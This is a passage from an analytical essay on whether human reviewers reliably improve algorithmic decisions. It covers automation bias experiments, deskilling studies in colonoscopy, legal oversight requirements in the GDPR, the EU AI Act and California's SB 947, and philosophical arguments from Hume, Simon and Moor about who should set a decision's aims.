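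Many errors may have little to do with haste, which would help explain the failure. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites evidence that gaps in knowledge contribute to wrong diagnoses about as much as mental shortcuts do, and that training doctors to avoid biases has had inconsistent benefits. If nothing a psychiatrist knows distinguishes the patients who will become violent, thinking for longer won't help her identify them. Recording a first answer doesn't guarantee a good final one either. Specialists recorded a first answer in all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, and four groups still ended up less accurate than the AI alone.

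### Evidence without a recommendation

Another measure is a hypothesis-driven interface, which helps people examine the evidence for and against each possibility but doesn't recommend one. A forensic analyst using one would see which features of a file match a suspect and which don't, but she would decide for herself whether it was a match.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this design with ordinary recommendations by using signal detection theory. The theory separates how well people can tell "yes" cases from "no" cases, which is their sensitivity, from how much evidence they need before they say yes, which is their criterion. Let $H$ be the share of true cases to which someone says yes, and $F$ the share of false cases to which she says yes. Then sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are

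$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)].$$

$Z$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about 1.5 for 93%, and about −0.5 for 31% and −1.5 for 7%. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a greater readiness to say yes.

Suppose two analysts each examine 100 real matches and 100 false ones.

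| Analyst | Real matches accepted | False matches accepted | Errors | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69 | 7 | 38 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Ready to say yes | 93 | 31 | 38 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The analysts are equally accurate and equally good at telling the two kinds of case apart, but one wrongly identifies more than four times as many people as the other. A study that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

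Benk and Miller gave 290 people puzzles that each showed 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. The other four groups had either a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, the recommendation with an explanation, the recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or the tools alone. Everyone did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten more without it.

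Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, it was 0.19 lower for those who saw a recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who also had the exploration tools, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for people who had the tools but no recommendation, which was not a significant difference.

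Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and conclude that hypothesis-driven interfaces protect people's standards of evidence. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak, because the criterion with the tools alone was only 0.10 higher than with a plain recommendation, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. People working alone were also very reluctant to say yes, with a baseline criterion of 1.16 in the researchers' model. If the AI said yes more often than they did, following it some of the time would have lowered their criterion. Whether a lower criterion is a bias depends on how often themes were present and how bad each kind of error is. It would be more worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false match could send someone to prison, than in a word puzzle.

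The participants were members of the public. Those who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different, so this knowledge did not protect them from the shift.

People using the hypothesis-driven interface took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those given a plain recommendation took 28.9. The hypothesis-driven group was no more accurate, although its sensitivity improved the most between practice and test. Leaving out the recommendation has another drawback when the algorithm predicts better than the reviewer, because it withholds the more accurate answer.

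### Feedback on outcomes

A reviewer who learns the outcome of each case can find out when the algorithm is right and when she is. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Julian Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers during the main task. Participants in a typical study made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice.

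Berger and colleagues then estimated average synergy for experiments with and without feedback. As before, $g$ is positive when people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone.

| Experimental conditions | Effect sizes | Average $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
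| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Both averages with feedback are positive, but their intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no synergy. The difference between feedback and no feedback is clearer when the AI gave explanations, at 0.60 with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations become useful once people can learn from outcomes which ones to believe.

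The reanalysis can't establish this, though the idea is sensible. None of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with otherwise identical people who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The results kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues accounted for the original meta-analysis's other factors one at a time, but the 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback apparently come from only four papers.

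One of those four, the study by Bansal and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Participants learned the correct answer after every question and were randomly assigned to see explanations or not. Those who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. The positive synergy may have come more from using an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other.

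Feedback can also mislead, as when Dietvorst's participants saw a better model make errors and became less willing to rely on it. Berger and colleagues found, in three datasets that recorded each decision, that people learned to follow a better AI over time, but only when the task offered informative signals. They warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. A radiologist whose patients all have a biopsy or a follow-up scan gets much better feedback than a bail judge, whose feedback is delayed and incomplete.

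### Training, accountability and planted errors

Training is the easiest measure for organizations to adopt. The best test so far is the trial in Pakistan, where doctors already trained to use AI still scored much lower when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial shows that doctors can complete such training and remain easy to mislead, but it had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped. Warnings have a similar record. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though she had warned them about its mistakes.

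Practice with known answers may do more than general lessons about AI. In the puzzle experiment, all five groups were better at telling real themes from false ones on the test than on the ten practice puzzles. But everyone had the same practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from repetition.

Accountability is supposed to give reviewers a reason to check carefully. The closest evidence in the maze studies comes from one with 114 people, in which overreliance fell as the payment for correct answers rose. But that payment depended only on accuracy, whereas officials can use a recommendation to protect themselves from blame, as the bail judges in Kentucky seem to have done. Holding reviewers accountable could therefore increase deference unless their managers reward good overrides as well as punish bad ones.

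An organization can plant errors by knowingly giving a reviewer wrong advice to see whether she catches it. When an algorithm is accurate, reviewers see errors so rarely that they stop looking, and planted errors address this problem. If a program errs once in 100 cases, adding four planted errors gives the reviewer five errors in 104 cases, which might keep her alert. The organization could also use the planted errors to measure $h$, and could mix in cases with advice known to be right to measure $f$.

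The experiments on automation bias that used planted errors weren't designed to test whether regularly planting errors makes reviewers more careful. Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors also takes many cases. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The organization must also know the right answer and intercept the false advice before it harms anyone. For example, a court could plant another man's conviction in a practice file, but it couldn't plant a wrong forecast unless it already knew how the defendant had behaved.

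### Loss of skill

These measures all assume that the reviewer can do the task herself. If she rarely works without the algorithm, she may gradually lose that ability (often called deskilling), and then she could not recognize a wrong answer however carefully she checked.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors began using it.

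Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the AI was off. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Inexperience can't explain it, because each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

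Something else that changed at the same time might explain the study's result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, which would have helped to separate these causes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

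Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. This could mean that AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or that patients and workloads had changed for examinations both with and without AI. Although doctors found fewer adenomas after AI was introduced, the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was almost the same per examination before and after (0.062 and 0.063).

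Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

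| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors did significantly better while they had AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the problem is closer to inattention than to lost ability.

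The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a decline in detection without AI. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for nearly two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI. The letter *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this finding "a reassuring signal", but learning could have hidden a decline in that study too.

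The usual suggestion for preserving skill is to have people work unaided some of the time. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. If the AI did cause the decline, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who took part in both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

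An organization can at least measure whether its reviewers are losing skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" tests and define drift as the change in a person's unaided performance divided by the time between tests. A judge whose unaided forecasts are right 65% of the time one January and 61% the next has a drift of −4 percentage points a year. They tested this measure only in a computer simulation, so nobody yet knows how well it would work with real reviewers. If the algorithm is more accurate than the judge, testing her on live cases would lead to more wrong decisions. A court could avoid that by using old cases whose outcomes it knows.

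## Laws that require a human reviewer

Legislators have required human reviewers for years, but rarely with any test of whether the reviewers can do the job. Many laws require only that a person take part in the decision. Some add that her involvement must be "meaningful", which roughly means that she considers the case herself and could change the result. Data protection regulators in the EU and Britain have said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and that a decision remains automated if a person has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

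Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" oversight in the policies that use the term, but he drew three requirements from them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions.

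The EDPS definition makes reliability a requirement, so a reviewer who spoils more decisions than she corrects is not meaningfully involved, however carefully she reads the files. The looser definitions also depend on reviewers being reliable, but less openly. A legislature that lets a reviewer override an algorithm to protect people from its errors assumes that she will mostly override it when it is wrong.

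How often a reviewer agrees with an algorithm is poor evidence of whether a person really made the decision, though some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is automated. EDPS reports that an audit of Viogén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the program were right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it 95% of the time. An office can also lower its agreement rate without reviewing anything. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 cases and a caseworker overrides 10 at random to look independent. On average she changes 9 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 1 error, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%.

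### What 41 policies require

Green collected 41 documents about human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they require.

| Requirement | Documents | Example | Weakness, according to Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Any nominal human involvement avoids the restriction |
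| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override the wrong recommendations |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | It has no clear definition, and the measures meant to achieve it work poorly or are very hard to carry out |

The first flaw he finds in these policies is that people cannot reliably do the job assigned to them. Much of his evidence comes from research on automation bias and misplaced overrides. He adds that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites a contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening program's errors. One office's success doesn't justify a rule that covers every office, but it does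 show that reviewers' reliability has to be assessed office by office.

Human review is difficult partly because of what the reviewer is asked to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that organizations give an operator "an impossible task" when they install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

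Green also cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk assessment. This is a problem for anyone relying on a judge to balance liberty against safety. The program gives a number for the danger but not for the harm of detention, which may change how the judge balances the two.

### How the reviewer takes the blame

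The second flaw is that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts new arrests. The court worried about errors and bias in such programs but relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

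Green finds the court's reasoning circular. Courts have no reason to use scores that are never allowed to change a sentence, but if scores are allowed to change one, the court's reassurance is empty. The court could, however, find that the score made no difference to one sentence without holding that scores never should. But that finding leaves the next judge with little idea how much weight to give a score.

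A requirement for human review also changes who gets the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

With a system that poor, even an excellent reviewer offers little protection. Suppose 4 matches in 100 are right, and a detective keeps all 4 and rejects nine-tenths of the wrong ones. About 10 wrong matches remain, so roughly seven in ten of the matches he pursues are wrong. Green accepts that the Detroit officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

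The Austrian employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" for its staff. An agency that does this can take credit for the algorithm's successes and leave a caseworker to answer for its failures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against using reviewers as scapegoats. When a reviewer misses an alert, it wants the organization to ask how many alerts she was handling and whether the procedures gave her a fair chance to act.

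### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm, and any human review of it, before using either. The agency starts with a written report, in which it first considers whether the use would be unjustified however accurate the algorithm was, as Green believes police use of facial recognition is. If not, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests, openness about the code and data, and the stakes, since an algorithm that could wrongly jail someone needs stronger evidence behind it than one that could send a reminder letter by mistake. The agency then uses its answers to choose one of four arrangements.

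| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm not trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Algorithm trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must then test the two together. It first runs laboratory experiments with members of the public, because these are quick and do no harm, and then tests the judges or caseworkers who would use the system. It also needs a plan to monitor these users afterwards, for example by checking whether they override recommendations more often for one racial group. Finally, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts,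 already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed their reports in public and voted.

This proposal places the burden of proof sensibly, but its test covers only half of what the reliability claim needs. Green asks for evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that adding it improves their decisions. The second part requires only augmentation, meaning that people decide better with the algorithm than without it, so an agency could pass even if the algorithm would be more accurate alone. Green can reply that bail needs discretion, so accuracy isn't everything. That is fair, but an agency should still publish the algorithm's accuracy when used alone, so that the public knows how much accuracy it is giving up.

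His default of leaving decisions to people until research supports the algorithm also has a drawback, since simple formulas have often matched or beaten experts. And he relies on councillors to judge a technical report. They have more time than a duty judge and can call witnesses, but whether they would spot a bad system is another empirical question.

### Appeal, dignity and accountability

Human review may still be useful even if its average performance is weak, because it may serve purposes other than making every batch of decisions more accurate.

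Appeals differ most clearly from the experiments, which mostly gave reviewers an ordinary mixture of cases. People appeal when they think the decision was wrong, and they often bring new evidence. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90% of all cases but in only half of those that people appeal. To improve on it across all cases, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. On the appeals, she only has to be more likely to override wrong advice than right advice.

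Appeals depend on people recognizing errors in their own cases. A man knows that he never committed the burglary on his record, but he can't tell that a 30% risk score should have been 20%. Green objects that appeals place the burden on people a decision has already harmed, that many of them lack the knowledge or money to appeal, and that a remedy may come too late. These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but they aren't reasons to prevent people from appealing.

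Dignity is another reason for review. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgment wherever a decision involves ethics and context, along with studies in which people found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. A woman about to lose her benefits may want somebody to listen to her and explain the decision, even if this doesn't reduce errors. But a caseworker who approves a score on a screen without meeting her does nothing for her dignity. The argument supports giving her a hearing, but not necessarily letting the official override the program. The official could listen, correct the facts in her file and run the program again. That would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must also make the final judgment, which is a version of the ends claim.

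Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and face consequences for it, but that person need not be the reviewer. The head of an agency chose the program, set the caseload and could withdraw the system, while the caseworker who reviews its advice may only be able to accept or reject it.

Green goes further and argues that even perfect reviewers would do harm, because they would make unjust systems harder to oppose. This argument is persuasive where accuracy isn't the problem, as with a program that extends surveillance, but much less so for a benefits program whose only fault is its mistakes. If reviewers removed those mistakes, the public would have good reason to drop its objections.

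### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's consent. If "solely" is read literally, an organization can avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision.

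The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the court considered the whole lending process, including the steps before the lender's decision. If the final decision depends decisively on the score, producing the score can count as the automated decision, even when someone at the bank can decide otherwise.

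Suppose 100 applicants score below a bank's usual cutoff, and a loan officer who may approve any of them refuses 98. On the literal reading, she made 100 human decisions. Under the ruling, a court can ask what determined the refusals. If the score did, it must fall under one of the three exceptions.

Under the ruling, therefore, the reviewer's behaviour matters more than her job description. Her behaviour is hard to interpret, because she might have refused 98 applications by following the score or because all 98 were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. EDPS suggests that organizations presume a decision is automated where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, though it offers this as practical advice and not as an interpretation of the law. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who from 2017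 used a program to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. The police were responsible for deciding on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program.

### A duty to enable awareness of automation bias

The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit, policing and the courts. The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

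Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch because the provider controls the screen and the instructions, and can use them to warn reviewers about automation bias, while the deployer controls the workload, the time for each case and the consequences of an override. All of these conditions affect how far reviewers defer to the system.

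Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will try to meet the duty by just adding a notice. A warning did not stop the students in the simulated flight from following bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice is also not enough in law, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They read the two articles together and conclude that deployers must address automation bias as far as they control its causes. Both are plausible legal arguments, but no court has confirmed them.

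A provider that takes the duty seriously could overdo it by filling the screen with doubts about its own system. Reviewers may then start to reject good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. The Act doesn't mention this tendency, known as algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human error more readily than a shift of power to machines. If so, the legislators were protecting human control for its own sake, which the reliability claim cannot justify.

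Enforcement will be hard because one mistaken approval doesn't prove automation bias, and repeating the reviewer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as approvals only seconds apart.

People may also disagree about the correct answer. In one example, a provider promises that its hiring program will select women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. The program picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. The reviewer has evidence of unfairness by the provider's standard, but her employer may still consider the selection fair, and European discrimination law relies less on such ratios than on context. Nobody can show that bias stopped her from overriding the program unless people agree that she should have overridden it.

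The Act also lets providers decide for themselves that certain systems on the high-risk list pose no significant risk, for example because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then doesn't apply to the system, although a reviewer may defer to it just as readily. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to consider automation bias before they claim this exemption. They also propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. Ideally, they would have providers test each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that European lawmakers would impose the expense.

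None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before they were due to start. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. The delay gives the standards body time to finish its work. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. Article 14 may therefore not apply to some older programs for years. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff about AI, but Mondaq's *The Digital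 Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the stricter requirements of Article 26(2) remain. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout the delay.

### Twelve assumptions and a Polish job centre

EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology, namely that a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. Seven concern people and systems together:

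- automation doesn't influence human judgment;
- a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it;
- reviewers have real authority to decide;
- people and machines work better in combination;
- reviewers have workable means of overriding the system;
- explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

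Human review can fail in several ways at once, as it did in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices there used a program to sort job seekers into three categories based on facts such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person received. An adviser saw the result and had the authority to change it, so on paper each job seeker had a human reviewer.

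The program presented its results in a way that made it hard for the adviser to check them against the person in front of her and notice mistakes. Her excessive workload left her too little time to correct them, and she lacked the training and clear guidance to know when a change was justified. In some offices, local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

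Together, these obstacles prevent more corrections than any one of them does alone. If an adviser has time to examine half of her cases properly, notices half of the errors in those, and gets half of her corrections past her manager, she corrects one error in eight. Training her to notice every error in the cases she examines would raise that only to one in four.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the main problem was the reviewers' instructions. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

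EDPS recommends better working conditions and training, outside audits, and a second reviewer for critical decisions. It also cites an existing use of planted errors, in which software adds fictional threats to security screeners' X-ray images and immediately shows the screeners whether they caught each one.

### California's law on dismissals

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

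The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and that a person corroborated the result. The employee may then ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

*California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a legal commentary in the National Law Review, gives the example of a program that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer opens his file and finds that he was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to dismiss him. This is a promising task for a reviewer because she can check the decisive fact in his file in a minute.

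But the law doesn't require her to open the file. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The enacted law is weaker because it also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the data that produced it. If a broken clock failed to record an employee's shifts, the timecards would confirm the program's mistake. An earlier version of the bill would have required an "independent investigation", according to California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, but the final law omits those words.

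The law lets the reviewer block the use of the output but doesn't let her add anyone to a list of dismissals, so her wrong overrides will mostly spare people whom the employer had grounds to discipline. A legislature that considers a wrongful dismissal much worse than a missed warning could therefore reasonably accept a fairly unreliable reviewer.

The law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so the word will cause disputes. An employer might claim that the score was only one of many factors. But once an employee shows that the employer used such a system to discipline him, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Putting this burden on the employer, which holds the records, eases the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier identify in European law.

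The law is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring and promotion. Newsom complained that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). A handful of other states are working on similar laws, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also cover those used in decisions to dismiss people, starting five months after California's law.

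California has also adopted Assembly Bill 1979, which PYMNTS describes as barring hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Such a rule reserves the judgment for a person whether or not that person is more accurate than the program.

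## The argument that humans must set the ends

Defenders of California's rule for hospitals need a reason other than accuracy, and they can find one in the authority version of the ends claim. It holds that humans ought to set the goals and values a decision serves because they are entitled to, whether or not a machine would choose better. It draws on an older idea that working out how to get something is a different job from deciding what to want.

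### Hume and Simon on facts and aims

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the idea its classic form in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. If he cared about neither, the total would not matter to him. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" covers wants and aversions of every kind.

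On Hume's account, a want can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit he wrongly thinks is delicious, or the person may choose means that won't get him what he wants. Hume accepts that a man who makes neither mistake is not being irrational, even if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

Like the merchant's total, the 30% in the bail case matters only to somebody who already wants fewer crimes or fewer people in jail. Hume also explains how officials can choose between values without noticing. Some wants, such as benevolence or the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A committee that sets the cut-off for detention at 30% may sincerely believe it has only read the data, when its calm preference for public safety decided the number.

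Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later became a pioneer of artificial intelligence, applied the distinction to the study of organisations in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Simonsen's *Simon, Administrative Behavior* summarises his view that decisions in an organisation rest on factual premises, which are knowledge about the organisation and its surroundings, and on value premises, which are its goals and its moral and legal constraints. The difference does not depend on certainty, so a wild guess about tomorrow's weather is still a factual premise, and an unshakeable conviction that parks should be free is still a value premise. Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024) opens with a passage on the same division, in which reasoning can begin only after someone has supplied both "should's" and "is's".

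One of Simon's examples is a park foreman who chooses between cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. How fast the grass grows is a question of fact, but whether the town cares more about neat lawns or safe roads is a question of value, which he can't settle by measuring the grass. He may not have to settle it himself, since the town council can tell him.

Hume's and Simon's arguments are not enough to establish the authority version. If they are right, an aim has to come from outside the calculation, but it doesn't follow that it has to come from a human being.

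### Three bans that Moor rejects

The philosopher James Moor tried to supply the missing step in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He first asks whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, making a decision is just picking something, as when a person takes a card in a card trick. In a broad sense, it includes examining and weighing the options. Arthur Samuel's checkers program made decisions in the broad sense. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and adjusted its scoring through practice until it beat a champion.

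Some people object that humans merely use computers to make decisions. Moor replies that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Americans use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. People can delegate power to a computer in the same way, and doing so gives it control.

Moor argues that computers' competence at making decisions should be tested task by task, including for the judicial and psychiatric decisions that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers altogether. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Moor thought the evidence left open whether they were right. But competence alone doesn't determine whether a computer *should* decide, so he also considers three general bans on computer decision-making and rejects each.

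The first would keep computers from making any decision that people want to make. Moor sees the appeal, since a computer could competently decide which shoe you put on first in the morning, but your life would be worse for it. But people might also want to make medical decisions that a computer makes far better. Moor thinks there is a powerful moral argument for leaving those to the computer if that would save many lives.

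A second ban would stop computers from making any decision that humans make more competently. This is usually sensible, but some factory work and long space journeys are so boring or dangerous that it might be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to put a person through the boredom or danger.

Moor finds the third ban, on computers making decisions that humans cannot override, the most reasonable on its face. As a counterexample, he imagines that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, that computers carry everyone more efficiently with far fewer deaths, and that the accident rate rises sharply when people override the computer. In that case, he sees a persuasive argument for letting the computers drive and making it practically impossible to override them.

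Such a ban would need better evidence than Moor's description suggests. Passengers may grab the wheel mainly when a crash is already likely. Suppose they do so in 100 emergencies and 40 end in a crash. That is a much higher crash rate than on ordinary journeys, but if 50 would have crashed anyway, the passengers prevented 10 crashes. An engineer would need to know what the computer would have done in the same emergencies, and researchers face the same difficulty with bail judges.

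If the evidence were good enough, though, Moor would stop relying on the passenger as a safeguard but still have people decide what the cars are for. His position therefore separates the ends claim from the reliability claim. Someone who agreed with him could conclude from the court studies that judges should stop overriding risk scores, and still insist that people choose the cut-off.

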